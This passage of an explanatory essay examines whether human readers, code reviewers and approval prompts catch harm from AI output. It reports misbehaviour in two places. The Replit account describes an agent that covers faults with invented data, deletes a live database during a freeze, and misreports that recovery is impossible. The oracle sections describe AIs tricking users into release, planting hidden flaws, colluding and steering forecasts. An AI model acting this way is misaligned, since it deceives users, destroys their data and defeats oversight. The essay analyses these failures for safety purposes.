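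In both studies, the researchers told the models to persuade, so the experiments measure how well models can persuade on instruction. They provide little evidence about how models tend to behave when a user asks for ordinary help, such as with a tax form.

### Evidence of benefit

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against the theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A model that answers a suspicious person with "CONFIRMED" can have much the same capabilities as one that goes through the evidence, but differ in what its developers trained or instructed it to do.

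A chatbot has also helped people with mental illness in a controlled trial. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Over four weeks, their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be in danger or the chatbot replied badly. Ordinary chat has no such independent reader, so we can't assume the same results for a teenager using a general-purpose app alone.

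No study has compared the benefits of ordinary chatbot use with its harms. Some of the roughly one million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning may be telling ChatGPT something they would tell nobody else. A good reply could save some of them, but those cases would not appear in lawsuits.

### What these harms reveal about models

The earlier formula for harm, *p*(1 − *c*)*a*, assumes a reader who can catch a bad output or leave it unused. When the reader is the victim, there is little independent catching to speak of, and often no separate step of carrying anything out. Most of what remains is *p*, the model's own contribution, and *s*, the chance that a harmful reply actually hurts the person who reads it:

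harm per output ≈ *p* × *s*

A low rate of such harm would therefore be better evidence of a good disposition than a low rate of accidentally deleted folders. It would still be an imperfect measure, because *s* depends on who is reading. A well-behaved model popular with people in crisis could do more harm than a worse one that accountants use for spreadsheets. The rate also depends on the safeguards companies add around the model. OpenAI, for example, moves some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions.

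Tests remove *s*, because no vulnerable person reads the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that after an update in October 2025, ChatGPT's replies followed OpenAI's rules in 92% of test cases involving psychosis or mania, up from 27%, and in 91% of those involving suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI cautioned that it had built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Choosing such cases almost guarantees the old model a low score, so the improvement in everyday conversations was probably smaller. Both this improvement and the decline in April came from changing the model.

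Many of the most serious allegations against chatbots involve conversations where no independent reader checked the output. We would expect this pattern if readers had been preventing harm elsewhere, but it would also happen if people in despair simply talk to chatbots a great deal. It is similarly unclear how much of chat's overall record is due to readers. Improvements in how models respond to distress also don't automatically transfer to other tasks. A model could pass all of OpenAI's tests of how it answers people in distress and still run a delete command on the wrong folder.

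## Can a system that only writes text do harm without persuading anyone?

Years before ChatGPT, researchers were debating whether a very capable AI would be safe if it could only answer questions. They called such a system an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define it as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The idea was attractive because an oracle would need people to carry out any action. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) also assumes that an oracle can influence the world only through its user.

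Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not think that only answering questions made an oracle safe. One common worry was that it might trick, bribe or blackmail its users into giving it more power. In informal role-plays, one person played a confined AI and tried to convince another to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) report in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that the AI players succeeded surprisingly often.

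### From oracles to tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that people in this debate pictured every AI as an agent trapped in a box. He proposed thinking of AI as a tool, like Google Maps. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but the tool then shows the user the result, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps does not score better when a driver takes the suggested route, so nothing in its design favors tricking the driver. Karnofsky accepted that a tool could misread a question and rank the wrong option first, and he called tools dangerous, though much safer than agents.

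Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would not keep using tools for long. If a human accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed, so traders have a strong reason to remove the human. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. Gwern also argued that a system able to act will become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to study and which experiments to run.

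Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to set the tool itself to work as an agent, because it may be the most capable resource they have.

The spread of agents has largely confirmed Gwern's economic prediction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies build agents on purpose because their users want them. This shows that people will turn tools into agents, but not whether a tool is safe while it remains a tool.

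*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed recent proposal for a tool of this kind. Its "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities, instead of imitating people or trying to please them. It would answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

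### The argument in steps

The case for relying on people to contain a text-only system can be reconstructed as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system produces only text.
2. Text has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it.
3. A person won't act on it in a harmful way unless the system persuades them to.
4. Therefore, the system can do harm only by persuading someone.

If a system that only writes text can do harm only by persuading someone, then either readers who are hard to persuade or a system with no motive to persuade them would be enough to prevent harm. Karnofsky's tool is meant to have no such motive.

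"Persuade" can mean two things here. In the strong sense, a system persuades someone by working to change their mind for some purpose. In the weak sense, it persuades anyone who believes its output, as people believe a thermometer reading. The third premise is easier to defend in the weak sense, but then it offers little protection, because an oracle is useless to people who never believe it, and people can believe a system that has no motives. The argument therefore needs the strong sense.

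The experiments on political opinions showed that language models can persuade people, but the routes below lead to harm without persuasion in the strong sense. For each route, it matters whether a careful reader would stop the harm and whether the model needs intent, meaning a goal of its own that the harm would serve.

### A user who wants the harm

Someone who asks a question-answering system how to build a weapon doesn't need persuading. They already have the goal, so the system can enable harm just by explaining the method, without any intent of its own.

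Bengio and colleagues accept that their design would not prevent such misuse by itself. They describe how a user could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal, telling it what happened after each action, and asking again. The system would still have no goals or memory of its own, but it would be part of a larger system that pursued a goal over many steps.

This route is more dangerous when the reader is a careful attacker, who tests the instructions and corrects the mistakes. Protection has to come from something other than the reader. Bengio and colleagues suggest technical guardrails, security around the system, and the law.

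### Honest mistakes

A route planner gives a driver directions to the wrong Newport, and the driver follows them and wastes an afternoon. This is persuasion only in the weak sense that the driver believed the directions. It requires no intent, as Karnofsky recognized when he allowed that a tool might misinterpret a question.

Careful readers catch some honest mistakes, but the experiments with planted errors give little reason to expect them to catch most. Being on guard against manipulation doesn't help much, because a suspicious reader looks for flattery, pressure or an odd interest in the outcome, and an honest mistake shows none of these.

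Gwern adds that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers. This can be sensible. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 10,000 answers and each check takes ten minutes. Even a reader who never misses an error would spend nearly 1,700 hours checking for each one found. Checking is worth that much time for a drug dose but not for a restaurant booking, so the reader has to know in advance which answers could do serious harm.

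### Flaws the reader can't see

Even a careful reader can miss a flaw that appears only in use. A program that sells theater tickets might work until two customers buy the last seat at the same instant. Every line can look right to a competent programmer, because the flaw lies in the timing. An engineer may likewise approve a metal bracket that is strong enough on the first day but cracks after a year of vibration. Neither has been careless, unlike a programmer who accepts code without reading it. Tests can find such flaws only if somebody thinks to test for them.

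This problem gets worse as the system becomes more useful. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one commenter thought driving directions were probably fine, but worried about big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them. They also expected such plans to provide most of the benefit of a very advanced AI. People would most want its help with problems they could not have solved themselves, where they are also least able to check the answer.

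An explanation from the system helps only if it covers the right things. Gwern cites Armstrong's point that a summary may leave out the one drawback people would have cared about.

A model can cause harm this way without intending to, just as human programmers often write flawed code by accident. A model with harmful goals could also plant flaws deliberately, and the reader might be unable to tell them from accidental ones. The strong form of the premise is therefore too narrow even for a hostile oracle, which could give people what they asked for with a flaw inside, without trying to persuade them of anything.

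Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe in advance. The list might contain "yes" and "no", or the names of research projects that need funding. In the second case, the user could fund the oracle's choice along with a random project from the list, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. A project name is too short to contain a hidden flaw, though the project may be a bad one. But an oracle restricted in this way can't provide a program or a bridge design, so it loses much of its value.

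### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some true answers still do harm. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines performative prediction as occurring when making a prediction can change reality, in particular the part the prediction is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give two everyday examples. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A traffic service that predicts an empty road attracts drivers who fill it, which makes the prediction self-negating. According to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), house-price estimates on the property site Zillow directly affect sale prices.

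Armstrong and O'Rourke provide a small numerical example. They trained a simple neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. One company earns 6 if nobody sees the forecast. If the forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes

profit = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × forecast

Publishing a forecast of 6 produces a profit of 7.8, which makes the forecast wrong. Only a forecast of 10.5 comes true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

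Economists studied how forecasts affect the outcomes they predict long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that influential economic forecasts would invalidate themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will come true even after publication, provided the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

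Sometimes more than one forecast would come true. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month if its customers stay calm and a 90% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. They will rush if a trusted oracle puts the chance above 20%. A forecast of either 2% or 90% would be accurate if the oracle gave it, but the 90% forecast would probably ruin the bank. Bengio and colleagues note that even a purely predictive system could, in effect, choose which of several self-fulfilling prophecies to provide.

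A careful customer can't prevent a bank run that a forecast has started. Checking the forecast would confirm it, because the other customers have read it too and are already withdrawing their money, so it is sensible for the careful customer to do the same.

A similar harm could develop more slowly in hospitals. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose the model predicts that patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant have less than a 10% chance of survival, and doctors don't offer ECMO below that threshold. Survival among these patients may then fall because they no longer get the treatment. If ECMO improves, nobody will notice that it could now help them, and the records will keep matching the forecast. Even an accurate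 model can cause this kind of harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn in the title of their paper, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* lists several conditions for such a prophecy, one of which is that someone finds the prediction credible enough to use. The doctors must therefore believe the model, but nobody has to mislead them. A doctor treating one patient will probably not notice that a prediction has fulfilled itself. Someone who studies many patients might, by comparing those who were treated despite a poor prognosis with those who were not treated. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses this comparison and the option of giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced.

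None of this requires intent, but rewarding a system for accuracy can have much the same effect. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however the predictions influence those outcomes. But such predictions can be nearly useless. In his example, an event's probability is always one percentage point away from the forecast, in the direction of 50%. Forecasts of about 50% are then right on average but don't indicate whether the event will happen. A forecast of 0%, by contrast, reduces the event's probability to 1%.

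A standard way to score a forecast is to square the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average error is about 0.25 for the forecasts near 50% and 0.01 for the forecast of 0%. A system scored on public forecasts can therefore do best by pushing the outcome to an extreme, whether or not that outcome is good for anyone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", in contrast to learning about the world as it is.

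Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual" oracle removes the reward for steering. People usually read its answer, but the oracle gets no reward when they do. On a few random occasions, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system later rewards the oracle for how closely it matched what happened. The oracle therefore learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the experiment with the imaginary companies, the error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the public ones.

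Bengio and colleagues would instead ask their system what would happen if its answer had no influence. The answer would be 2% for the bank and 6 for the company, but 6 is wrong for an investor who wants to know the actual profit. This approach suits warnings better. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out to be self-negating.

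### Text that goes to software

In the earlier example of complaint labels, a payment program issued wrong refunds based on the model's text, which nobody had read. The model persuaded nobody in any sense, so the second premise is false. The harm also required no intent. A careful reader could have stopped many of these refunds.

Karnofsky argued that programmers who can separate the calculation from its execution can choose to display the result instead of acting on it. They can as easily have the program act on it. A systems administrator who commented on his post described routinely writing something that answers a question and then, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. The commenter had learned from many errors how to do this safely, but still got surprises.

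Someone can connect a model to a payment program years after its release, without changing the model or telling its developer. Whether a model is an oracle depends on what people attach to it, so no test of the model alone can establish that its text will always go to a person. *LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the related concern that language models which seem largely harmless as tools could speed up dangerous agents once those arrive.

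### Influences too small to notice

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town every morning by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. With 2,000 cars on each route, the trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

A navigation app then starts recommending a short lane that links the two narrow roads, so that drivers can avoid both wide ones. The first driver to try it gets across in about 40 minutes. Once everybody follows the advice, all 4,000 cars use both narrow roads, each of which now takes 40 minutes, so the trip takes 80. But a driver who goes back to an old route would need 85. The app gives each driver correct advice, but everyone arrives 15 minutes later than before.

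This is Braess's paradox, and Gwern notes that people regularly accuse navigation apps of causing it, especially in Los Angeles. Careful drivers can't prevent it, because each one who checks the advice finds it right. A traffic engineer who looks at the whole town could notice the problem and close the lane. The app can cause this harm without any intent, just as the rent-setting algorithm discussed earlier did.

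Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a version that does need intent. Suppose an oracle's designers are confident that messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 different answers, are safe. A user has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits, and asks each of two oracles for half of the answer. Each half is safe alone, but the two oracles could cooperate to make the combined message dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke would prevent this by scoring the first oracle's answer and shutting that oracle down before starting the second. If the first answer can't be scored on its own, using two oracles isn't safe.

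### What survives of the premise

A system that only writes text can do harm without persuading anyone, but its text does no harm until someone or something responds to it. This is close to a truism, but it shows that protection has to come from whoever or whatever responds. That may be an attacker, a payment program or thousands of drivers, and many of them have no reason or no opportunity to stop the harm.

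A person can stop the harm only if several conditions hold. The text must reach them before it takes effect, and they must not want the harm. They must be able to recognize the danger from the text and what they already know. Their refusal alone must also be enough to prevent the harm. A systems administrator who reads a command that would delete the wrong folder meets all these conditions. A bank customer who reads the forecast of 90% fails the last one, because the bank can collapse even if that customer leaves their money in.

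Removing a system's motives, as Karnofsky and Bengio et al. propose, would prevent deliberate manipulation and planted flaws. It would not stop a user who wants to do harm, an honest mistake, or a wrong label that goes straight to a payment program. Bengio et al. seem to recognize this, since they add guardrails to a system they designed to have no goals.

The original premise is closest to true in the case that most worried the oracle researchers, where a capable system has harmful goals but only well-meaning people read its text. Such a system would have to get its readers to do something they would refuse to do if they understood the consequences. It could try to persuade them, but it could also give them a design or plan whose dangers they can't see.

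## What became of reading code once models wrote it?

Software developers were among the first people to use a model's work without reading it. They already had a strong tradition of reading each other's code, and much of their work leaves a public record, so the change can be traced in some detail.

### From single lines to whole programs

GitHub Copilot, which reached its first users in 2021, suggested the next line or two in gray as a programmer typed. The programmer pressed Tab to accept the suggestion or kept typing. GitHub reported in 2023 that users accepted about 30% of suggestions. People surely accepted some bad lines in a hurry, but they made a separate decision about every few lines, and they had just been thinking about what should come next.

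Chatbots could write a whole function at once, and agents could also edit a project's files directly and run the result. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, described what he called "vibe coding" in a post that Willison (2025) quotes in full in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. Karpathy spoke his requests aloud, pasted error messages back without comment, and let the code grow beyond what he could easily follow. "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

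Simon Willison, a programmer and widely read blogger, soon complained that people were using the term "vibe coding" for any programming with AI. He reserves it for building software with a language model without reviewing the code. In his view, a developer who reads the model's code, tests it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else is simply developing software. His "golden rule" for serious projects was to add no code he couldn't explain. He encouraged vibe coding where little was at stake, but warned beginners about passwords, private data and services that charge by use.

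### Diffs, pull requests and code review

Suppose a small online shop wants to offer free shipping on orders over $50, and a developer has an agent make the change. The developer can view the change as a diff, a list of the lines it adds and removes. If several people work on the program, the developer or the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared version. In a code review, somebody reads the diff, asks questions, and approves the change or requests a different one. Merging the pull request then adds the change to the shared version.

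This diff might contain only one important line, which compares the order total with 50. The program runs without errors whether that total is taken before or after discounts, but a reviewer who knows the shop might ask which is intended.

Formal code review began with Michael Fagan's inspections at IBM, which he described in 1976. These inspections had six stages and could take up to 3% of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026). Review has since become much lighter, but developers at large organizations still spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it.

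### How much code models write and people check

Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 report on the state of code. The developers reported that AI accounted for 42% of the code they committed, or saved to a project's permanent history. Although 96% did not fully trust AI code, only 48% always checked it before committing it, and 38% said it was harder to review than their colleagues' code.

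*The Hype Meets the Data*, a 2026 blog post, gives a higher estimate from a survey of 7,258 web developers. It reports that the share of code they attributed to AI doubled in a year, from roughly 28% to 56%. The survey's organizers warn that developers who already use AI are more likely to answer a survey about it (quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*).

The 48% is hard to interpret. A developer who skips only the most trivial changes would not count as always checking, while one who runs the program once and sees no error might. Sonar also has a commercial interest in unchecked code. Still, more than half of these professionals admit to committing at least some AI code without checking it.

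Many developers nevertheless supervise their agents. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. Someone can supervise an agent this closely without reading its code, for instance by approving its plan and trying out the finished feature.

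Reading everything an agent writes would take a lot of time. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words between user messages. Many users also have no training in reading code. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Success counted as verified if there was evidence such as a passing test or the user's confirmation. People outside software can therefore get working programs, but these figures don't measure whether those programs are equally safe.

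### What happens to agents' pull requests

The largest public record of agents' work is *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Most studies of how people review these pull requests use a smaller set of 33,596 from projects that at least 100 users have starred, or bookmarked.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of those 33,596 received no review. AI tools alone reviewed 59% of the rest, so humans helped review only about 16% of the total.

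Comparing pull requests by agents and by people in the same projects is a fairer way to judge whether many people have stopped reading code, as that result seems to suggest. The percentages below are calculated from Duma and colleagues' counts.

| Review received | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| From AI tools only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| From at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

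In these projects, people were about as likely to comment on an agent's pull request as on a person's. But about 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% of those on people's. Excluding those and other routine commands, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 pull requests by agents and 74 per 100 by people. These figures still include remarks like "thanks", and a developer who reads an agent's code carefully before opening the pull request may leave no comment.

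Review of agents' work also seems to have recovered after a careless start. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked projects over time and found that more than half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to nearly 14%, the usual level for pull requests by people. Projects still merged agents' changes several times faster than people's, with less discussion.

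For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, however, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. It is debatable whether that developer should count as a reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than people's depends on how that developer is counted.

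Individual reviewers may still be growing less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents during 2025. The share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share for which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects did not rise over those months.

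Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it closely. But reviewers who find fewer faults also have less to comment on, however closely they read. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. The reviewers also took longer to respond, with a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, probably because they had a longer queue rather than because they read more slowly.

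Reviewers reject many of the pull requests that agents submit. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 4,274 rejections among 11,048 closed pull requests by agents, or 39%, in projects with at least 500 stars. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. But automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents, according to earlier research cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026).

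These figures all come from public projects, mostly fairly popular ones that do some code review. Someone who vibe codes a private app and puts it online may never open a pull request, so the figures largely leave out the code that people read least.

### Why professionals read less

Willison's own practice changed within about a year. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he admits that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for software that other people depend on. Agents had become reliable enough at routine tasks that he expected the code to be right. He compares this to his time as an engineering manager, when if another team handed over an image-resizing service, he would read the instructions, use it, and look at its code only if something went wrong.

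The comparison bothers him, because a team of people has a reputation to lose and Claude Code doesn't. He also sees a risk of what safety researchers call the normalization of deviance, where people get used to breaking a rule because nothing bad has happened yet. Each time unread code works, he becomes more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

Reading less can be reasonable if the code has improved enough. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote, in a post that Willison quotes, that coding agents "basically didn't work" before December 2025 and "basically work since". If a model makes few enough mistakes, its unread code can cause as few accidents as a worse model's code that people review well. But if a team makes ten times as many changes and the rate of harm per change stays the same, total harm also rises tenfold.

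The volume of code is also the first reason developers give for skimming it. Agarwal and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the arguments in them, and built a causal theory by hand. In these accounts, agents multiply the amount of code while the number of reviewers stays the same. If a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, the 200 lines a programmer might once have written in a day take 40 minutes, and the 2,000 lines that Willison says an agent makes possible take nearly seven hours.

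Untidy code used to warn reviewers that its author might have been careless, but models write tidy, conventional code even when it is wrong. When no person has thought the change through, a reviewer also has nobody to ask why a line is there. These are practitioners' opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, and Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as something to test.

### Company rules

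Some companies have made it a policy not to read code. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to servers and databases, published its AI team's rules in February 2026. The rules forbid people to write or review code. Instead, the team describes how users should be able to use the product, hides the descriptions from the coding agents, and tests the software against them, using simulated copies of outside services such as Slack.

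In December 2025, Amazon had an outage that involved its own coding agent, Kiro. The company blamed badly configured permissions rather than AI, but it then required a colleague's review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This rule adds human review of risky access but doesn't require anyone to read every line of code.

Other developers decide case by case how closely to check an agent's work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article by Anthropic, describes an engineer who left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. An engineer at another company checks each action by hand when an agent works on production systems.

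### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was vibe coding an app on Replit and posting about his progress. Replit is a service where a user describes an app and an agent writes, runs and hosts it. Lemkin was enthusiastic at first, but then found that the agent had covered up faults with invented data, including a database of about 4,000 people who didn't exist.

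About nine days into the project, Lemkin declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had seen empty results from the database, "panicked", and acted without permission, though a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it.

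The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company started to separate development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Reading the app's code would probably not have saved the database. The agent deleted it with a command it ran while working, so even a careful review of every diff could have missed the deletion. Someone approving each command before it ran could have refused this one, if they understood what it would do to live data.

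Reading might have helped with the earlier trouble. A programmer who looked through the code and the records would have had a good chance of noticing thousands of invented people, and might have stopped trusting the agent before the freeze. But vibe coding appeals to people like Lemkin because they don't have to be programmers to do it.

The missing safeguard was technical. Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction to the agent, and nothing in the system enforced it. If the agent had been limited to a practice copy of the database, the same command would have destroyed nothing of value.

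### What other checks catch

Programmers have long had safeguards that don't depend on anyone reading the code. A test runs part of the program and checks the result against the expected one, such as free shipping on a $60 order. A type checker reports places where the program treats one kind of data as another, for example by adding a price to a customer's name. Version control keeps every earlier version of the code, so a team can undo a bad change. Staging means trying a change on a copy of the system before customers see it.

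Fatigue doesn't affect these checks, and human review was never as thorough as its reputation suggested. Monperrus cites a Microsoft study that concluded reviews rarely found deep logic errors and were more useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. He argues that agents should now take over routine review, because people who review agents' code tend to approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

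Monperrus presents no new experiment, and his evidence on what human reviewers miss is stronger than his evidence that agents do better. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026), every automated reviewer scored substantially lower than human reviewers, although the tools often wrote more comments. The tools rarely raised problems with design, maintainability or documentation, which reviewers often need to know the project to spot. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but a model that reviews code may still overlook the same mistakes that a similar model made in writing it. Monperrus acknowledges this risk for security flaws, and he suggests having several different models review each change to reduce missed defects in general.

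Models have produced security flaws that such reviews could catch. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot tasks in which security mistakes were likely, and about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks and found flaws in 45% of the results. Both tests predate the models of late 2026, and neither measured how many flaws a reviewer would have caught. In Sonar's survey, users of its own checking software were 44% less likely to report outages from AI-written code. That is consistent with automated checks preventing outages, but companies that buy such software may also be more careful in other ways.

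### What they miss

A program can pass all these checks and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the shop owner meant $50 after discounts, but the agent assumed $50 before discounts. If the agent also writes the tests, they will repeat its mistake and pass. The type checker will not report an error, because both totals are amounts of money. Staging helps only if somebody tries an order with a discount. Version control can undo the change later, but by then the shop has paid for shipping it did not mean to offer.

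The owner doesn't need to read code to catch this mistake. They could prevent it by writing down the rule more exactly, or catch it by looking at a few sample orders. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' study describes checking results this way as "tasting the dish" instead of reviewing the recipe. It works for faults that show up in the samples, but security holes and rare timing errors usually don't.

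Code review also teaches the reviewer how a system works. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that was building a product quickly until the eighth week, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey investigated with them, nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. She calls this loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt" and the failure to record goals and reasons "intent debt".

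Storey offers the story as an illustration, and teams lost track of their own software long before language models. A larger study from the same university suggests how AI can make the problem worse. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 software students through a semester-long team project. Some left more and more decisions to AI until they were stuck with code they had produced but couldn't understand, and then relied on AI even more to get unstuck. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show how many would have got stuck anyway.

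Other students kept or regained control. They had the AI work in small steps they could test, edited its plans before it wrote any code, and asked it to explain the results. Some said relaxed deadlines had given them time to learn enough to judge its work.

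## Does asking for approval put the reader back?

Permission prompts are meant to stop commands like the one that wiped Jason Lemkin's database. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

When an agent asks for approval before acting, a person stands between the model's output and its effect, as the reader does in a chat. The evidence so far on how much harm that person prevents is discouraging.

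### Why approving a command differs from reading advice

Someone who asks a chatbot how to free up disk space is thinking about the disk when the answer arrives, but a developer who has told an agent to fix a checkout page is thinking about that page, or something unrelated, when a prompt to approve deleting a folder appears. In a long session, such prompts can appear dozens of times. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents at work, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

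The two situations also have opposite defaults. A chatbot user who does nothing is safe, because the advice isn't carried out. At a permission prompt, doing nothing stops the work. One keystroke approves the command, while a refusal often means explaining what the agent should do instead. Chatbot users ignore many suggestions, which keeps *a*, the share of uncaught outputs that people act on, below 1. At a prompt, *a* is close to 1 because a user who sees nothing wrong has little reason to refuse, so nearly all the protection has to come from the catch rate.

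Approval prompts often give the user little information about the action they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. The paper examines 290 incident reports. Uninformative prompts contributed to the incident in 31 of them, and in 80 the user had let actions run without prompts. Such reports can't show how often a prompt prevented an incident.

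### Warnings, habits and human oversight

Research on security warnings gave designers reason to expect that people would pay little attention to approval requests. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of the Android users they studied paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. People also habituate to warnings, responding less as they see more of them. But design can make a large difference. In a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate but only 33% of Firefox's.

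Automation bias adds to the problem. When an agent proposes a command, its previous 40 have usually been right, so the user has learned to go along with it. In 2022, the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Drawing on findings like these, he argued that people can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies therefore legitimize flawed algorithms without fixing them. In his view, an agency should have to present evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

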